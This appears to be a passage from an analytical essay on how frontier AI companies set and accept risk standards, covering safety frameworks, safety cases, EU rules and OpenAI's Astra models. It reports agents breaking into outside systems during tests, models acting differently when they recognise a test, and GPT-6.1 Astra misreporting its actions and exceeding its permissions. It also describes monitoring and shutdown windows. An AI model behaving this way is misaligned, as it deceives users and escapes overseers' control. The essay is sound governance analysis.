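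An investor who dislikes these risks can refuse to buy Anthropic's shares, but everybody else is exposed regardless. The company's seven founders own nearly 500 million shares and will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026). A trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company will choose most of its directors, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Unlike most companies, Anthropic therefore gives people who will not profit some say over the risks, but the public cannot elect or remove the trustees.

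Anthropic can reply that the people exposed to the risk will benefit too, since its prospectus says AI could help cure major diseases. Under Fischhoff's rule, Anthropic would have to show that this benefit outweighs the risk even for a farmer who never uses Claude and may never be able to afford the cure.

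## How the risks of frontier AI are accepted in practice

In the United States and Europe, a company can release a new AI model without first asking a regulator whether the risk is acceptable. The developers of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, have written their own rules for deciding this. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. These documents list the dangers the companies watch for, the tests they run and the safeguards they expect to have before continuing to develop or release a model.

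### Thresholds instead of risk limits

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger set safeguards or a halt, whereas a nuclear regulator limits the chance of an accident. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new ways of causing such harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

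A speed limit works in a similar way. Police can measure a car's speed but not its chance of crashing, so the law limits speed. This is reasonable because decades of records show how the risk of a crash rises with speed. AI developers can measure how well a model finds flaws in software, but nobody has records linking those scores to the number of disasters.

The risk also depends on who can use the model, because small chances of catastrophe add up across users as they do across laboratories. A model that only 100 vetted researchers can use is less likely to cause a catastrophe than the same model with 100 million users, but it reaches the same threshold in both cases.

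Safety therefore depends mostly on the safeguards and on the standard for deciding that they are good enough. OpenAI restated its standard in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026 and now publishes regular reports on the remaining risk, such as its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

| Developer | When the standard applies | Wording of the standard |
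|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Before release at High; during development too at Critical | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | At each stage from training to release | Protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access" |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Before training or release | Safeguards "keep risks below acceptable levels" |
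| Anthropic, August 2026 | In its risk reports | Expected harm is "low", or catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Before an outside launch, once a model reaches a threshold | Risks "reduced to manageable levels" |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two people could agree on this definition, and that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such harm, and still disagree about whether OpenAI had sufficiently minimized the risk.

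The verbal risk estimates in Anthropic's August report can be read as very different probabilities. Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning that they pursue harmful aims in nearly all situations, without anyone having noticed. It adds that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who took these phrases to mean 1 per cent and 60 per cent would put the chance of an unnoticed, unmitigated problem at 0.01 × 0.4, or 1 in 250. Another who took them to mean 0.1 per cent and 75 per cent would get 1 in 4,000, which is 16 times lower. Both figures probably overstate the risk of catastrophe, because such a model might never attempt anything catastrophic.

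### Marginal risk

Developers often ask how much a model adds to existing risk, which is called its marginal risk. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues recommended this comparison for models that anyone can download, because people were blaming such models for dangers that search engines already posed. For example, withholding a chatbot does not protect anyone from information that is already in a chemistry textbook.

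OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if it is "net new" compared with a baseline, for which it suggests the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date keeps AI models released since then out of the baseline.

OpenAI may also adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The framework also requires OpenAI to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but they would still let OpenAI lower its standards because a rival's were weaker.

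Two careful companies could create a large risk this way. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent if neither company releases a powerful model, 0.9 per cent if one does, and 1 per cent if both do. If each company expects the other to go ahead, each can truthfully say that its own release adds only 0.1 percentage points, even though the two releases together add 0.9.

The same thing can happen over time. If each new model is allowed to raise the existing risk by up to a tenth, a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent could grow to 0.67 per cent after 20 releases and 4.5 per cent after 40. Five developers that each released four models a year would reach 40 releases in two years. If they instead had to compare every model with the original 0.1 per cent, and the risk could rise to no more than 0.15 per cent, the fifth such increase would exceed the limit.

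The French railway rule also compares a new system with an old one, but there the new train replaces the old one. When an AI developer releases a slightly riskier model, its rivals' models usually stay in use, and people may keep copies of those that anyone can download.

Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. A single company can't make its rivals stop, so it is reasonable for it to ask how much its own release would change the risk. A government can restrain all the companies at once, so it should compare the total risk with the total under different rules rather than accept each company's marginal figure.

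### Safety cases for AI

After its agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, OpenAI said in September 2026 that structured safety documents should come before any further frontier reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from which attempts succeed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

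A developer writing a safety case can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it, or that the model is unlikely to try. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models improve. Once OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity, for example, it can no longer argue that the model is unable to attack well-protected systems, so its case must rely on the controls and the model's behaviour.

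An AI model, unlike a valve, may recognise a test and change how it acts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, acknowledges this problem. In one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised OpenAI because people tend to expect better behaviour in tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. OpenAI also monitors real work and has other AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave.

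Even perfect monitoring would leave a lot of uncertainty about how often serious breaches occur. If a model completed a million tasks without one, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the breach rate at about 3 per million. At 100 million tasks a day, there could be up to about 300 breaches a day. The developer would also have to start counting again after a major change because, as OpenAI warns, evidence about one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next.

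*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In established industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of a project and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about release, when a developer argues that its tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with claiming that an airliner is safe because it did not crash during testing. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument connecting the two. If a model failed 500 hacking tasks, for instance, someone would still need to explain why those tasks resemble what attackers would attempt.

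They also worry about "paper safety", the box-ticking that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a related objection that developers would do better to collect evidence than to write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. OpenAI's plan to require documents during training partly answers their criticism, but a model's developer makes many important choices before reinforcement learning begins.

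### Who signs

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own staff, advises the company's management, which decides whether safeguards are good enough. Under the September guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist all approve a training run, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He would like the board and ordinary technical staff to be able to object too. In its November account, OpenAI says that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board, but it does not make clear which decisions the group must see.

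Developers have begun to let outsiders check their work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal models, data and staff in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports but not findings that are merely unfavourable. He argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

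At Anthropic, the trust that will choose most of the directors has had more say since April 2026. Anthropic says the trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report, and that the reviewers need the trust's approval. These outsiders can embarrass a company that ignores them, but the company still makes the decision.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a score, supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored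 54 per cent.

| Part of the framework | Median | Copying the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would tolerate, most scored near zero on looking for previously unidentified dangers, and seven scored zero on internal audit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share, but Stelling and colleagues found that companies often wrote only that they "may consider" doing so.

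Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written frameworks, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. They acknowledge this, and also that scoring involves judgement. Most of them work for SaferAI, a French non-profit, and their criteria follow a framework that some of them helped propose. They did the scoring before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Their finding about risk tolerance is the hardest to dismiss, because anyone can check whether a company's framework states a limit.

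A company might score badly because nobody yet knows how to do better, or because it hasn't made the effort. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish these cases by sorting the field's unsolved problems into those without scientific agreement, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it. A missing internal auditor belongs in the last group, since banks and airlines already have auditors. The low scores for analysing risk are easier to excuse, because even a company that matched the best performer on every criterion would score only 39 per cent.

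Choosing the standard late arguably belongs in the middle group. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in ordinary risk management, an organisation decides at the planning stage how to judge whether a risk is acceptable. A developer that waits for the results before deciding what "sufficient" means can fit the standard to the model, as NASA's managers fitted theirs to the damaged seals. Planners also often do not know exactly what they are judging. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that a frontier model's abilities change with the tools and instructions its users give it.

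American law may give developers more reason to keep their commitments vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework, and a violation is much harder to prove when the framework promises "appropriate steps" than when it promises to stop at a measurable point.

### The European test

The European Union asks for more in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, which could harm the public on a large scale.

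A developer that signs must explain how it will decide whether these risks are acceptable. It normally defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also justify why staying within a given tier makes the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

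The Code covers the overall risk as well as each risk separately, so a company cannot accept small risks one at a time and ignore their total. But the company still chooses the risk tiers. A regulator who thought the accepted risk far too high would have to show that the company's justification was inadequate, because the Code sets no limit for the company to exceed.

Meta declined to sign the Code. OpenAI signed it and wrote a separate document for the purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document states that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so OpenAI could in principle reach different conclusions about the same model under the two frameworks.

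Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lawsuits that followed that summer's incidents were filed in the United States. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until independent reviewers had approved its guardrails. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

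### Has "safety" lost its engineering meaning?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accuse AI developers and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". In a 2025 paper on military uses of AI, they argue that these groups have replaced established safety methods and terms with vague ones of their own. Nuclear engineers have to meet risk limits that society has accepted, but AI companies set their own and justify loose ones by pointing to an arms race or to speculative dangers. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet the same limits as other equipment whose failure can kill people.

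The table of standards supports much of this criticism. Nobody can test a claim that a risk is manageable, as an engineer can test a claim of one failure in 10,000 years. Feakins and colleagues found that the term "safety case" has similarly lost meaning.

However, Khlaaf and Myers West make the older limits sound more democratic than they were. Britain's limit for accidents that kill 50 people came from ministers who had to decide whether to close existing plants, and the airliner standard depends on an arbitrary guess about the number of possible failures. Their advantage is that they are public and numerical, so critics can show what is wrong with them. Such a limit would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, since nobody can list everything people will use it for. A missile guidance system that contains the same model has a definite use, so Khlaaf and Myers West's argument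 is strongest for weapons.

Another complaint is that the frameworks cover too few harms. Andrew Maynard, who studies new technologies at Arizona State University, uses the term "orphan risks" for dangers that organisations overlook because they are hard to measure or are nobody's responsibility. He defines risk as a threat to something people value, which can include their dignity or way of life as well as their health.

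OpenAI's framework could easily leave some harms with no one responsible for them. Under it, the company tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A slow harm that people could in theory reverse would not qualify, even if it affected millions. For example, students might gradually lose the ability to write. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 and handles it through other policies. A company cannot track everything in one document, and a short list may get more attention than a long one. But a document that leaves out some risks can't be used to show that the company's overall risk is low.

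### Why developers want flexible standards

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

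Anthropic (2026) presents the change as a response to more than two years of experience. It says that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it hoped, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It also fears that if careful developers stop, less careful ones will set the pace of development.

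Some of these reasons are good. A threshold written in 2023 may describe the wrong danger in 2026, and a company that follows it anyway will waste effort. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a reason for a wider safety margin, and competition doesn't change how dangerous the model is. The competitive argument supports going ahead only if the company's model makes the world safer than it would be with the rivals' models alone, and every company is inclined to believe this about its own model.

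In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argues that the old policy clearly read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said it would pause only when others did if it had always meant that. The complaint is fair, since the promise may have led employees, customers and officials to trust Anthropic more. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July with a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

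Flexible rules can also allow more caution. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November 2026, just before selling shares to the public. At the end of that month the company postponed training its next generation of models from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company wanted better protection against theft of its models and higher standards of alignment, and that it said no incident had forced the delay. The shares rose 8 per cent that day, so investors seem not to have minded. Still, a delay of at least six weeks is much easier to accept than one with no end date, and a different chief executive could use the same flexibility to go faster.

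### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model, Astra. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Treating the model as dangerous before the evidence was complete was a sound use of a threshold, because if the model had proved less capable than feared, the precaution would only have delayed the work.

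OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. Under the framework, OpenAI can release such a model only if its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. That phrase was both the claim OpenAI had to make and the limit on the risk it could accept. The evidence came from tests of the model and its safeguards, and such tests are better at finding weaknesses than at showing that none remain.

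The restrictions limited part of the risk. OpenAI runs Astra on its own computers, so it can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern about a model's activity, and expects them to pause that activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a central control can then stop the model's output within 35 seconds. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after a monitor detected a problem, and for much longer if no monitor detected it.

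None of this limits the worst loss. OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets a minimum for how bad an outcome must be, but no maximum. If thieves copied the model, OpenAI could not switch off their copy. thezvi would accept some expected damage from AI training if it were well within what OpenAI could pay and OpenAI did pay, but he thinks unlimited damage is very different. By that test, and by this reference's definition, the risk from Astra was only partly bounded.

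OpenAI's management accepted the risk. The company's customers could decline to use Astra, but a hospital could not opt out of the risk that an attacker would use Astra to break into its network.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month later, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

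A capability threshold alone would not have caught this, because the problem was how the model tended to behave rather than what it could do. OpenAI in effect used GPT-6 Astra as the limit and rejected a successor that behaved worse. The marginal comparison worked in favour of safety here, but it would have been less protective if GPT-6 Astra had also behaved badly, since a slightly better successor would then have passed.

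OpenAI did not claim that GPT-6.1 Astra was safe to release, so the public did not have to accept any risk from its release. Some risk remained inside the company, which planned to keep training the same underlying model to build later versions. That risk depends on how well OpenAI isolates and monitors its research, and OpenAI says the summer's incidents showed why it should not rely on isolation alone.

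The decision is good evidence that people at OpenAI can stop a release, but the company gave up fairly little by making it. Customers already had a powerful model that was only weeks old, and Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business because users would not have liked the new model. The decision would have been a harder test if GPT-6.1 Astra had been just as deceptive but far more useful than anything a rival sold.

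OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2, which its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes as having stronger safeguards. The company tests this model for misleading users and exceeding its permissions, the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. Before it has the results, OpenAI could publish how often a model may do these things and still be released, which would make its next decision easier to check.
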